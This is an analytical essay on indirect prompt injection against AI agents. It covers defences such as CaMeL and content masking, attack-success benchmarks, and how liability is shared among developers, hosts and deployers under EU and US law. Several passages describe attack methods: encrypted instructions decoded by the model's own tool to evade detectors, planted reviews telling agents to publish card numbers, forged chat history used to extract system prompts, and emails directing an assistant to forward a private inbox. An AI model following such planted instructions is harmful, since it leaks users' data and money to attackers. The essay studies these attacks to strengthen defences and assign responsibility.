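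Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes two detectors that are separate from the model's own judgement. The first inspects what a tool returns, such as a web page, and flags text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. The second examines the action the model is about to take and blocks it if it looks dangerous. An attack has to get past both. The attack on Grok shows how text can get past the first kind of check. The attackers encrypted their instructions and persuaded the assistant to decrypt them with its own programming tool, so the instructions became readable only after the checks.

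Attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many published ones, including some whose designers had measured a success rate of zero.

### Separating planning from reading

Training and screening leave the model that reads a stranger's words in charge of what happens next. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes that power away from it. For the travel agency customer who asked about visas, it would work roughly like this:

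1. A planning model sees only the customer's request. It writes a short program that searches for the visa rules, opens a result, extracts the requirements and sends them to the customer.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. The planning model never sees the pages.
3. When a step involves understanding text, the software gives the text to a second model, which has no tools and can only return an answer.
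4. The software records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each action, a checker compares these records with a set of written rules and can block the action or ask a person to approve it.

The forum comment that told AI assistants to email the booking file would have no effect, because the program has no step that emails files. If the customer had instead asked the agent to email the file to an address given on the forum, the program would have that step. The checker could then block the email because the address came from a page that strangers can edit.

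Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The security is provable because it follows from how the software works, so an attacker gains nothing by trying again with different wording. CaMeL also requires the models to process nearly three times as much text, which makes the agent slower and more expensive to run.

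The guarantee covers what the agent does and where its data goes, but not whether what it reads is true, so the second model can still report a false visa rule. CaMeL also works poorly for tasks where the plan has to come from the content, such as following an installation guide. Someone also has to write the checker's rules, and if the rules are too strict, users get so many approval requests that they may stop reading them.

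Even so, CaMeL weakens the claim that developers have no alternative. For many routine tasks, an agent can plan before it reads, so a developer who lets it change its plan as it reads has chosen flexibility over a stronger security guarantee. In December 2025, Google announced a related safeguard for Chrome, in which a separate model would check the actions proposed by the browser's agent without seeing the content of the pages.

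### Attack success rates

An attack success rate depends on the attackers as well as the model, so it means little unless we know how many attempts they made and what they could learn from them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Its 464 participants could see the conversation their text would enter and the exact action they had to cause, and they could revise their text after each failure. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn, since real attackers know less. But the rates average beginners' attempts with experts', so a skilled attacker might do better. Staff of several developers and two government institutes co-wrote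 the paper, so the developers helped design a test of their own models.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used fixed attacks instead, placed in user-editable text on copies of six websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted link or button. Buttons were more than three times as effective as links, and mentioning the user's task in the planted text raised the success rate up to nearly sixfold. Attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded only 17% of the time, one of the lower rates, but this is weak evidence of security because the agent completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks.

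Anthropic's September card has several tests, some of them run by Gray Swan, the company behind the competition:

| Test | Model | Attempts | Could attackers adapt? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models | 271,588 in total | Yes | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Korgul and colleagues | 6 models from 2025 | 630 per model | No | 13% to 43%, average 25% |
| Anthropic, fixed attacks | Fable 5.1 | 1, then 15 | No | 0.1%, then 1.0% |
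| Anthropic, coding | Fable 5.1 | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 56.87%, or 12.80% with input detectors |
| Anthropic, browser | Fable 5.1 | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | No, attacks written against an older model | 2.64%, or 0% with input and action checks |

The effect of the attacker's skill is clearest in the coding test. An earlier version of the automated attacker succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. A version trained for longer, on more varied attacks, succeeded in 90.93% on the same scenarios. Detectors cut that to 18.21%, but the attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this attacker far better placed than a real one because it trained on the test scenarios.

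The same test revealed a weakness that only the developer could fix. When a request triggers a filter against misuse for hacking, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in this test came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The precaution against hacking therefore appears to have made these attacks easier, although the requests that triggered the filter may also have been harder, so the change of model may not explain the whole difference.

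Comparisons between companies are also rough. In July, at least one of 15 fixed attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, after Gray Swan had added 670 new attacks and nine scenarios, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, although some requests in those tests also went to older models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes.

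The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on another July result, in which no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts each and all safeguards on. If the 1,290 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.23% at 95% confidence. Ten attempts in the same scenario are not fully independent, so the true rate could be higher. The test also covers only attacks that work immediately. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) found no benchmark for attacks that plant something in an agent's memory and take effect in a later session.

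### What a 1% rate means

Planted text gets another chance to work each time an agent reads it. If each of *n* independent injections has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Suppose an agent follows 1% of the injections it encounters. A resident's agent that reads 50 web pages a day reads 18,250 a year. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection, as Khodayari and colleagues found in their archive, the agent will encounter about 0.15 injections a year, and the chance that it follows one is about 0.15%. If an attacker sends five injections a week to an accounts clerk whose agent sorts incoming mail, that agent will encounter 260 in a year, and the chance that it follows at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁶⁰, or about 93%.

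The resident's small risk adds up across the developer's users. With a million such users, the same agent would follow about 1,500 planted instructions a year, most of them probably harmless pranks. Cutting the share it follows from 1% to 0.1% would prevent more than 1,300 of these. No single user would notice the difference, so customers do little to reward the developer for the improvement.

Repeated attempts are usually less independent than the formula assumes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, at least one would have succeeded 38% of the time in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. Some scenarios seem to resist nearly every attack, while others fail after a few. The clerk's risk is therefore probably lower than 93%, but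 still much closer to that than to 1%.

### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless.

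A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant safety requirements, including cybersecurity requirements. A developer that still controls its software also remains responsible for defects caused by an update, or by the lack of one needed to keep the product safe.

Under the Directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the developer still owes the injured person the full amount. The recitals give the example of an attacker who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. The developer can try to recover the money from the attacker afterwards. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce the award.

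The argument that nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection does not fit the Directive's defence for unknown risks either. That defence applies when scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, and developers have known about prompt injection for years. They would do better to argue that an agent which resists nearly all attacks is not defective, because nobody is entitled to expect perfection. Both sides could then use the test results as evidence.

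The Directive's main weakness here is that it does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy. It compensates individuals only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use for work. If a planted instruction made an agent delete someone's family photographs, that person could claim, but the victims of the licence-key scam could not, nor could the travel agency's customer whose passport details ended up with a thief. Those victims depend on contracts, data protection law and national rules on negligence. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it.

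### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is closer to a direct duty to resist tampered input. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err. These requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

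An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, so its provider would have to prepare for hidden text in a CV. Agents that buy software licences or answer questions about visas usually would not be classed as high-risk. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to test their models against attack and reduce systemic risks. Those duties apply whatever the model is used for, but they target large-scale harm.

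Article 15 gives victims no right to compensation, but it can help them claim it under the Product Liability Directive. Under that directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The developer can then try to rebut the presumption.

### Product liability in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the point.

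Courts in many states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A claimant could point to CaMeL or a competitor's detectors as the alternative. The developer would reply that CaMeL completes fewer tasks and costs more to run, and a court would have to decide whether those drawbacks made it an unreasonable choice for the product. The developer's case would be stronger for a general-purpose assistant than for an agent that only answers customers' questions about bookings.

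A company that supplies only the model could rely on the rule for component makers, who are generally liable only if the component is defective or they substantially helped build it into the final product. A model might count as defective if it follows planted instructions unusually often. If it does so no more than a typical model, the company that connected it to a mailbox or a payment card might face the claim instead.

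As in Europe, the type of loss may matter more than the quality of the design. Under the economic loss rule, most US states do not allow product liability claims for financial loss without injury or damage to other property. A user whose agent paid a scammer would usually have to rely on consumer protection law or on their contract with the developer, who normally writes it.

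## The content host's share

A victim who cannot recover a loss from the agent's developer may try to recover it from the owner of the page the agent read. How much the owner could have done to prevent the loss depends on who put the text on the page.

### What a host can do about each origin

A duty of upkeep achieves nothing when the attacker owns the site, but most scammers rent space from a hosting company, which can take a site offline once somebody reports it. The company that hosted the licence-key site could have done this, although it probably had no reason to look at the pages before a complaint. Even after a takedown, a scammer can quickly rent space for another site.

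An honest website owner should already be taking precautions against break-ins, such as requiring a second login step for editors, updating software promptly and setting up alerts for changes to important pages. An intruder who can plant a sentence for agents can also plant a false bank account number for people. Agents therefore add little to what a council has to do to protect its website, though they may increase the harm if that protection fails.

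An email host is often a large provider that already scans every message for spam and viruses. It could also strip invisible text before an assistant reads the message, but a visible malicious instruction may look like any other request.

The case for giving the host a duty is strongest when contributors post on an honest site. The host invites them to post, designs the form they use, decides where their posts appear and often profits from those posts. It also knows which parts of its pages contributors wrote, while a visiting agent has to guess.

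Site owners know less about advertisements and other material that outside companies add while a page loads. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, cites measurements showing third parties on 92% of web pages, with a median of 66 on the thousand most popular sites. Those third parties bring in others, so about half of websites display content they did not load themselves. An owner can reasonably take responsibility for a comment section, but may not know which company supplied an advertisement.

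### Cross-site scripting

Websites have dealt with dangerous contributions before. In *cross-site scripting*, a visitor posts a comment that contains a small program. If the site copies the comment into its page unchanged, the next reader's browser can't distinguish the program from the site's own code and runs the program with that reader's access to the site. The program might read the reader's private messages or post in their name.

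Web developers treat this as a flaw in the site and expect the site to prevent it, mainly by *escaping* what visitors write. In HTML, the language of web pages, an opening angle bracket can begin a piece of code. The site's software replaces each one in a comment with a short sequence that the browser displays as a bracket, so the attacker's program appears as text instead of running.

Escaping works because HTML's grammar specifies which characters can switch a browser from reading text to reading code. The site can escape those characters in every comment without judging which comments are malicious, and an innocent comment about programming still displays as written.

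English has no characters that mark the start of an instruction. "Send the booking file to this address" could be an attack on an agent, a line in a novel or part of a travel agency's help page. A *sanitizer* is software that removes code from visitors' posts, and Iqbal points out that injected plain text passes through it because the text contains no code.

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) calls the equivalent attack on agents *cross-site prompting*. In its example, a customer asks an agent to order the best-reviewed bow from an online shop. A review on the product page contains an instruction to reply to it with the customer's credit card details. The agent is using the customer's account, so it can publish the card number with the shop's ordinary reply button. Blocking connections to unfamiliar websites would not help, because the agent never leaves the shop's site. The shop could help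 by refusing to publish any reply that contains a card number.

Villa and Tan conclude that no filter can provide provable security against cross-site prompting without censoring all user content. Sites can fairly be expected to prevent cross-site scripting because escaping is easy and reliable, but they can take only partial measures against cross-site prompting. This makes cross-site scripting a weaker precedent for holding sites responsible.

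Browser makers also did much of the work against cross-site scripting. Browsers stop one site's code from reading another site's data, and they enforce the rules that a site publishes about which scripts may run on its pages. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits describes attacks on several browsers with built-in agents. The attacks work much like cross-site scripting, and the company blames them on the browsers' inadequate isolation.

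Websites remain unsafe even though a reliable precaution exists. According to Iqbal, cross-site scripting has ranked first or second every year since 2020 on a list of the most dangerous software weaknesses kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. An agent therefore could not safely trust every page even if every host had a duty to protect its pages.

### Sites that add a chatbot

Some sites run their own agents, which makes them both host and deployer. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) studied 17 ready-made plugins that add a chatbot to a website. The plugins were on 10,417 sites in an August 2024 web archive and on 17,474 by April 2025. In a check of 200 of these sites, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

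Eight plugins, used by about 8,000 sites, failed to protect the conversation history. With these plugins, the visitor's browser sends some or all of the earlier conversation back with each new message, and the plugin doesn't check it for changes. A visitor can therefore add messages that the chatbot never wrote. Seven of the eight also accepted forged messages labelled as the site's standing instructions.

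Kaya and colleagues tested this on 300 live chatbots that used the most popular plugin. Asking for the chatbots' confidential standing instructions worked 1% of the time, while asking with a forged message worked about 55% of the time. The attacker here is the chatbot's own user, so this isn't indirect prompt injection. It also has a conventional fix: keeping the history on a server or signing each message so that the plugin can detect forgeries. Leaving the flaw unfixed is therefore stronger evidence of carelessness than failing to stop every hostile sentence.

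Fifteen of the 17 plugins were open to indirect injection because their tools copy text from the website into the chatbot's reference material without separating the site's own text from what visitors wrote. Kaya and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen online shops using the most popular plugin. Customers could post reviews or comments at 41 of them, and 36 displayed these on product pages. At 13 shops, the chatbot repeated details from customers' reviews, so an attacker could have reached it by posting a review. The true share may be higher, because the team asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

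Seven plugins increased the risk by giving the copied text the same priority as the site's standing instructions. In a simulated water-bottle shop, Kaya and colleagues planted a review containing instructions for the chatbot to search for a competitor's bottles and show the results. The attack succeeded up to five times as often when the plugin did not label the text as coming from a tool. Even with the correct label and strict standing instructions, it succeeded roughly 5% to 10% of the time.

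### What hosts can offer agents

Most of the available precautions work only if the agent does its part:

| Precaution | What the host does | What the agent must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hidden text | Strips invisible text from contributions | Nothing | Possible with existing filters |
| Labelling | Marks reviews, comments and adverts as untrusted | Limit what the marked text can influence | Research prototypes and a browser trial |
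| Structured data | Publishes facts in set fields | Read only the fields it needs | In use for search engines; tools for agents in trial |
| Signed data | Attaches a signature that reveals later changes | Check the signature and decide whom to trust | In use for some images; proposed for web text |
| Removal on notice | Deletes reported text | Record where it found the text, so someone can report it | In use for reports from people |

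A host can prevent commenters from hiding text by not letting them choose its colour, size or position. This is easier than detecting each trick afterwards, and commenters rarely have a good reason to write in white on a white background. Removing hidden text from a whole page is harder because sites hide some text for good reasons, including menus that open on a click and labels for screen readers. Attackers could still write in plain view, but readers might then notice and report the text.

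Labelling would keep the text on the page and tell agents who wrote it. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, tested a system built on such labels:

1. The site's owner marks the parts of each page that it cannot vouch for.
2. Software replaces those parts with placeholders such as "review" before the agent sees the page.
3. If the agent needs to know something about a review, it puts a question to a separate model that can read the review.
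4. The separate model may answer only with a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, so it can't pass on an instruction.

The labelling took little work, since 15 to 30 short rules per site covered all the untrusted regions on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. Nikolić and colleagues tested three models on ten purpose-built websites. The agents completed about as many tasks with the system as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost, and no attack succeeded in a separate test. As with CaMeL, the separate model's answers can still be false.

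The guarantee also depends on complete labels. Iqbal notes that in one of Nikolić and colleagues' tests, a single mislabelled element raised the attack success rate from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% under a defence that only warns the model. Iqbal argues that owners can't label everything, since outside scripts keep adding content after the page loads.

Two of the new defences work without any labels from the host. Iqbal's system records which script created each part of a page and shows the model one element at a time. In tests on 1,091 real web pages, 12.8% of attacks got past its planning stage, compared with 73.1% for a conventional agent. The attacks that got past Iqbal's planning stage could at most produce a request for the user's consent. Villa and Tan's system uses a model to infer who wrote each part of a page, then hides or disables whatever the task doesn't need. It cut the average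 success rate of three pop-up attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 29.9% to 26.6%.

These results weaken the case for a duty to label, but hosts still affect how well such systems work. Villa and Tan's system relies on clues such as a "Reviews" heading. In a sample of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, 94 contained something an agent could click or fill in and had no such clue before it. In most of those 94, that element was a link, which is low-risk if the site follows the established rule that opening a link must not change anything in a visitor's account. Providing clear headings and safe links would be a modest duty for hosts, and it would help people too.

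Structured data, like official registers, helps only if each field limits what can be entered in it. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,996 injections in structured data, mostly in the kind of block that search engines read.

A signature shows who published something and whether anyone has changed it since. *AI Identity* (2026) describes C2PA, a standard for signed records that travel with a file and list how it was made and edited. OpenAI attaches these records to images from DALL·E 3. For web text, *Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new format for agents and a signed record of where content came from and how much people supervised it.

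Signing pages could help against some break-ins. If the council keeps its signing key off the web server, an intruder who takes over the server can't produce a valid signature for an altered price. But if the publishing software signs whatever an editor saves, an intruder with a stolen editor's password can get the altered price signed. A signature over a whole page would also cover the comments on it, including malicious ones, and scammers can sign their own pages.

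### Chrome's guidance for WebMCP

The most developed official guidance for hosts covers WebMCP, the Web Model Context Protocol. It lets a site offer agents *tools*, such as a product search function, so they don't have to work out which buttons to click. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's site for web programmers, describes it as a proposed standard. Sites can try it with real visitors from Chrome 149 onward.

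*Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025), a Microsoft presentation from November 2025, distinguishes two ways a tool could carry an injection. The site can put one in the tool's description, or an attacker can insert one into the tool's output. An honest shop might expose agents to the second kind by offering a tool that returns customer reviews.

Chrome for Developers' guidance to sites (2026), published in June and updated in September, recommends several precautions:

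- Add a label called `untrustedContentHint` to tools that return visitors' posts or data from elsewhere.
- Add `consequentialHint` to tools that do something serious or irreversible, such as booking travel, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first.
- Add `readOnlyHint` to tools that change nothing.
- Let only trusted outside sites use the tools.
- Keep each tool's description under 500 characters and its output under 1,500.

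The first label applies to a whole tool. If one tool returns both the shop's prices and its customers' reviews, the agent can't tell from the label which text to distrust, so a careful shop would offer a separate tool for each.

The labels have no effect unless the agent responds to them. Chrome for Developers' guidance to agent builders (2026) recommends telling the model what the first label means and setting the labelled text apart, either between markers or in an encoded form. Markers add little text, but an attacker who guesses the closing marker can make an instruction appear to be outside the labelled text. Encoding prevents this but makes the text about a third longer. In both cases the model still reads the hostile text, whereas Nikolić and colleagues' system keeps it away from the model that takes actions.

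Dishonest sites could exploit the labels. An agent loses little by believing a site that calls its own content untrusted. But the guidance tells agents to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise, so a scammer could label a payment tool as read-only to avoid a request for confirmation. Agents should treat that label as a claim by the site and verify it independently before making a payment.

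WebMCP is unfinished. Di Maio noted that the February 2026 draft was not on the standards track of the W3C, the web's main standards body, and that its security section contained only a note linking to another document. According to minutes from W3C (2026), the group working on WebMCP had no draft of a formal threat model in mid-May, but decided to begin a wider review by security and privacy specialists.

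### Objections from hosts

*WebMCP hands publishers the liability. Nobody's saying so*, an article on a marketing consultant's website, objects that agent builders earn the money while websites take the risk. The article cites no law, and Chrome's guidance creates no legal duty. But the worry has some basis, because a court could use published guidance as evidence of what a careful site does, much as the Louisiana court used the highway department's manual.

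Many hosts gain little from automated visitors. Bandara and colleagues cite a mid-2025 figure that Anthropic's crawler fetched 73,000 pages for every person it sent back to a website. But that crawler collects pages in bulk, and a shop earns the same from a sale whether the customer or the customer's agent clicks the button. It would be reasonable to expect a site that offers tools to agents to do more about security than one that simply doesn't block them.

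Cost is a better objection for small sites, though some of the work is light. According to *Intent to Experiment*, the Chrome team's notice about the WebMCP trial, a simple version requires only a few additions to a site's existing forms. Kaya and colleagues built a tool that finds visitors' text on a page for about $0.05. On ten online shops, it consistently identified the right sections, with one false identification. But someone has to know the work is needed, and Search Engine Journal notes that on most teams, securing the tools will fall to web or marketing staff, not security specialists.

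The companies that supply software to small sites could do much of this work for them. In October 2024, Kaya and colleagues reported the forged-history flaw to the makers of all eight affected plugins. The maker of the most popular plugin, which ran on roughly half the affected sites, moved its message handling to its own servers by December. The maker of the second most popular added a warning to the plugin's logs but left it vulnerable, because some customers' set-ups depended on altering messages. Most of the others didn't respond or took no action. When the team told the two largest makers about the risk from customers' reviews, neither acted to reduce it. A duty on these suppliers would cover thousands of sites whose owners may never have heard of prompt injection.

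A third objection is that hosts who fear liability will delete lawful speech. A forum that deleted every post containing a known injection phrase would also silence people discussing the problem, since more than half of Khodayari and colleagues' matches in the web archive were false alarms. Labelling avoids much of this harm because readers can still see the post, though a wrong label may lead an agent to ignore a useful review.

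Some sites also have good reasons to address agents. Owners have long used a file called robots.txt to list the pages automated visitors should leave alone, but AI agents do not always respect it. Some owners therefore write their objections into the page, as Khodayari and colleagues found. Others set a test to spot automated submissions, such as a form with an instruction for any AI filling it in to include a particular word.

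Such messages are tampered input by the definition used so far, since their writers want to change what an agent does, but they shouldn't all count as wrongdoing. A notice such as "Automated visitors may not copy this page" states the owner's wishes and leaves the agent free to report the refusal to its user. An order to ignore earlier instructions and produce random numbers can ruin the user's work without explanation. An owner who tells an agent to send its user's files elsewhere cannot reasonably claim to be protecting the site.

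A workable rule would let site owners refuse access, state conditions and ask visitors to identify themselves, but not use an agent's powers against its user. Content shouldn't break the rule just because ordinary visitors don't see it. They don't usually see robots.txt either, and people don't generally consider it deceptive.

### Section 230 in the United States

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an American court can't treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a stranger's comment on a forum made an agent leak a customer's passport details and the customer sued the forum, the forum would argue that it was being sued for publishing the comment, and it would probably win.

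Reporting the comment to the host first would probably not make the host liable. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts with Kenneth Zeran's phone number on them. Zeran complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts. The court reasoned that liability after notice would encourage companies to delete whatever anyone complained about, including lawful speech.

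The protection does not cover what a site writes itself, so the owner of the licence-key site could not use it. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), another appeals court rejected a claim that Yahoo had been negligent in leaving up fake profiles, but allowed a claim based on an employee's promise to remove them. If a marketplace promised agents' users that it would screen its listings, it might have to keep that promise.

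A victim could also sue over the site's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a feature that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. The court let the case proceed because the claim concerned the company's own product design, not somebody else's post. A shop might face a similar argument if it offered agents a tool that returned unlabelled reviews. The shop would reply that the review caused the harm and that deciding how to present reviews is part of publishing them. No settled rule covers this situation, or one in which a shop's own chatbot paraphrases a planted instruction.

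Section 230 also protects sites that remove material in good faith because they find it objectionable. American hosts can therefore delete prompt injections, but federal law gives them little reason to, so their incentive comes mostly from protecting their reputation and keeping their customers' goodwill.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, a hosting service is not liable for a user's illegal content if it doesn't know about the content, or removes it promptly after learning of it. The host also loses this protection against claims for damages if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. Losing the protection does not by itself make a host liable, because the victim still needs a claim under national or other EU law.

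Hosts must provide an easy way to report illegal content electronically. A report counts as giving the host knowledge if a diligent host could tell from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. These rules apply to small hosts too, although the Act exempts small companies from many of its additional duties for online platforms.

Whether a hidden instruction is illegal content depends on its purpose. The Act's definition covers information that breaks the law in itself or in relation to an activity. A comment telling agents to transfer money to its author would probably qualify, since EU law requires member states to criminalise fraud committed by interfering with computer data or systems. An instruction to praise a product might break consumer law, but a forum volunteer could hardly tell whether it did from a short complaint. Telling agents to write a poem is probably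 lawful, and so is refusing them permission to copy a page.

Hosts may ban lawful injections in their own terms of service, so that moderators would not have to decide whether each one is a crime. They must then apply the terms fairly, and they must normally tell the person who posted the text why they removed it. Hiding text from human readers would be easy to ban in comments, where it has almost no honest use.

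The European rule resembles the American road authority's duty to repair a sign within a reasonable time after notice. The main difference is that a road authority may also be liable for failing to discover a sign that has been missing for weeks, whereas the Act forbids governments from imposing on hosts a general duty to monitor what users post. The contrast is sharper in the United States, where a town that ignores a report of a missing stop sign can be liable but a forum that ignores a report of a planted instruction is probably protected.

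If a host's duty begins with notice, someone also has to give that notice, and the user of a hijacked agent may never open the page containing the planted text. A report under the Act should give the content's exact location, which an agent's log could supply. Developers whose detectors flag planted text could send these reports automatically, with a copy of what the agent received in case the text is gone by the time a moderator looks.

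## The deployer's and user's share

With outgoing email switched off, the travel agency's agent could not have emailed a customer's passport details to the thief, no matter how it responded to the forum comment.

### Why the deployer

Suppose an agent encounters *n* planted instructions a year and follows a share *p* of them. If each one it follows causes a loss of *L*, the expected yearly loss is *n* × *p* × *L*. The developer mostly affects *p*. The deployer affects *n* by choosing what the agent reads, and *L* by choosing which secrets the agent holds and what it may do.

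In the accounts clerk example, the agent encounters 260 planted emails a year and follows 1% of them, or 2.6 on average. If each of those cost $10,000, the expected annual loss would be $26,000. A payment limit that held each loss to $100 would cut it to $260. To match that, the developer would have to lower *p* from 1% to 0.01%. Attackers could then raise it again with better wording, which would have no effect on a limit that ordinary software enforces.

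The deployer also profits from the agent, and the injured person usually deals with the deployer. The agency's customer has a contract with the agency and may never have heard of the developer.

A payment limit works even if deployers are right that they can't inspect a model to see which sentence will mislead it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) goes further, advising that an agent "is not ready for deployment" if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

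A vendor's claims may also mislead a deployer. A deployer who reads that all 1,290 attempted browser attacks failed might conclude that the agent is safe to connect to anything. That is a good reason to let the deployer recover money from the vendor, but not to leave the deployer's customer unpaid, since the customer never relied on the claim.

Recovering the money may be hard. secureagentics, a newsletter on agent security, points out that Anthropic's commercial terms leave business customers to decide whether the model's output suits their purpose. Customers must also indemnify Anthropic (cover its costs) if somebody sues over how they used the output. The newsletter describes a recent meeting with a chief executive who assumed the model's provider would be responsible if the model went wrong. Some buyers can negotiate. According to the law firm FKKS, deployers can ask vendors to indemnify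 them for an agent's unauthorised actions, and vendors can demand human oversight in return. Neither promise binds consumers or regulators.

Tight limits can also remove the reason for having an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A travel agency that followed this literally could not let an AI agent handle bookings.

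Limits can vary with the task, however. An agent answering a question about visas needs the web but not the booking file, while an agent changing a booking needs the file but not a forum. Some tasks do need everything at once, and a deployer that takes the risk because the work is profitable can reasonably treat the losses as a cost of doing business. The objection is stronger when the product offers no suitable setting. If the agency can't switch off outgoing email without losing the whole product, the developer has effectively made the choice.

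### Limits that software enforces

The basic precaution is *least privilege*, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and only while the task lasts. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an imaginary organisation that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time because the records show a trusted agent doing its job.

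A list of allowed sources reduces the number of strangers whose text reaches the agent. It helps least with sites that publish user contributions, such as forums, because the agent still reads what commenters post there. A list of allowed destinations may help more, because an attacker who wants data needs somewhere to receive it. The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 recommends blocking network connections by default and permitting only the necessary ones, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. Even that would not stop an attack like the one in Villa and Tan's example, which takes place entirely on a permitted site.

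Giving an agent its own accounts limits what an attacker gains by taking it over. An agent with its own mailbox can't read its user's old messages, and its actions are recorded separately from a person's. The NCSC advises giving each agent a unique identity and passwords or keys that expire quickly. A separate program can also add the key to each request, so the agent never holds a secret it could reveal.

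Spending limits cap the loss but don't prevent it. A limit of $50 would not have stopped the $3.00 licence payment. A rule that the agent may pay only businesses the company has paid before would have stopped it, though it would also delay purchases from new suppliers.

Without logs, a deployer may be unable to tell a host which page to clean or tell a regulator who was affected by a data leak, though logs alone do not prevent attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved, and denying the agent permission to alter the logs. It also acknowledges these logs are large, repetitive and hard to search.

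A deployer also needs a way to stop the agent. The NCSC advises that ending the agent's program may not be enough, so the deployer should also be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns least privilege into a test that a deployer can apply before switching an agent on. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

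- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

If a task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions, or the deployer should have some other reliable check.

Meta's main example is an email assistant. A spam message tells it to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one of the properties breaks this attack, but each version of the assistant still has weaknesses:

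| Property removed | How the assistant works | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | A criminal takes over a friend's account, or a friend forwards a stranger's message |
| Private data | It has no access to real messages, for instance because it runs in a test environment | A planted message makes it send spam |
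| Power to act outside | It writes only to trusted recipients, or sends a draft after a person has checked it | It gives a false summary, or the person approves the draft without reading it |

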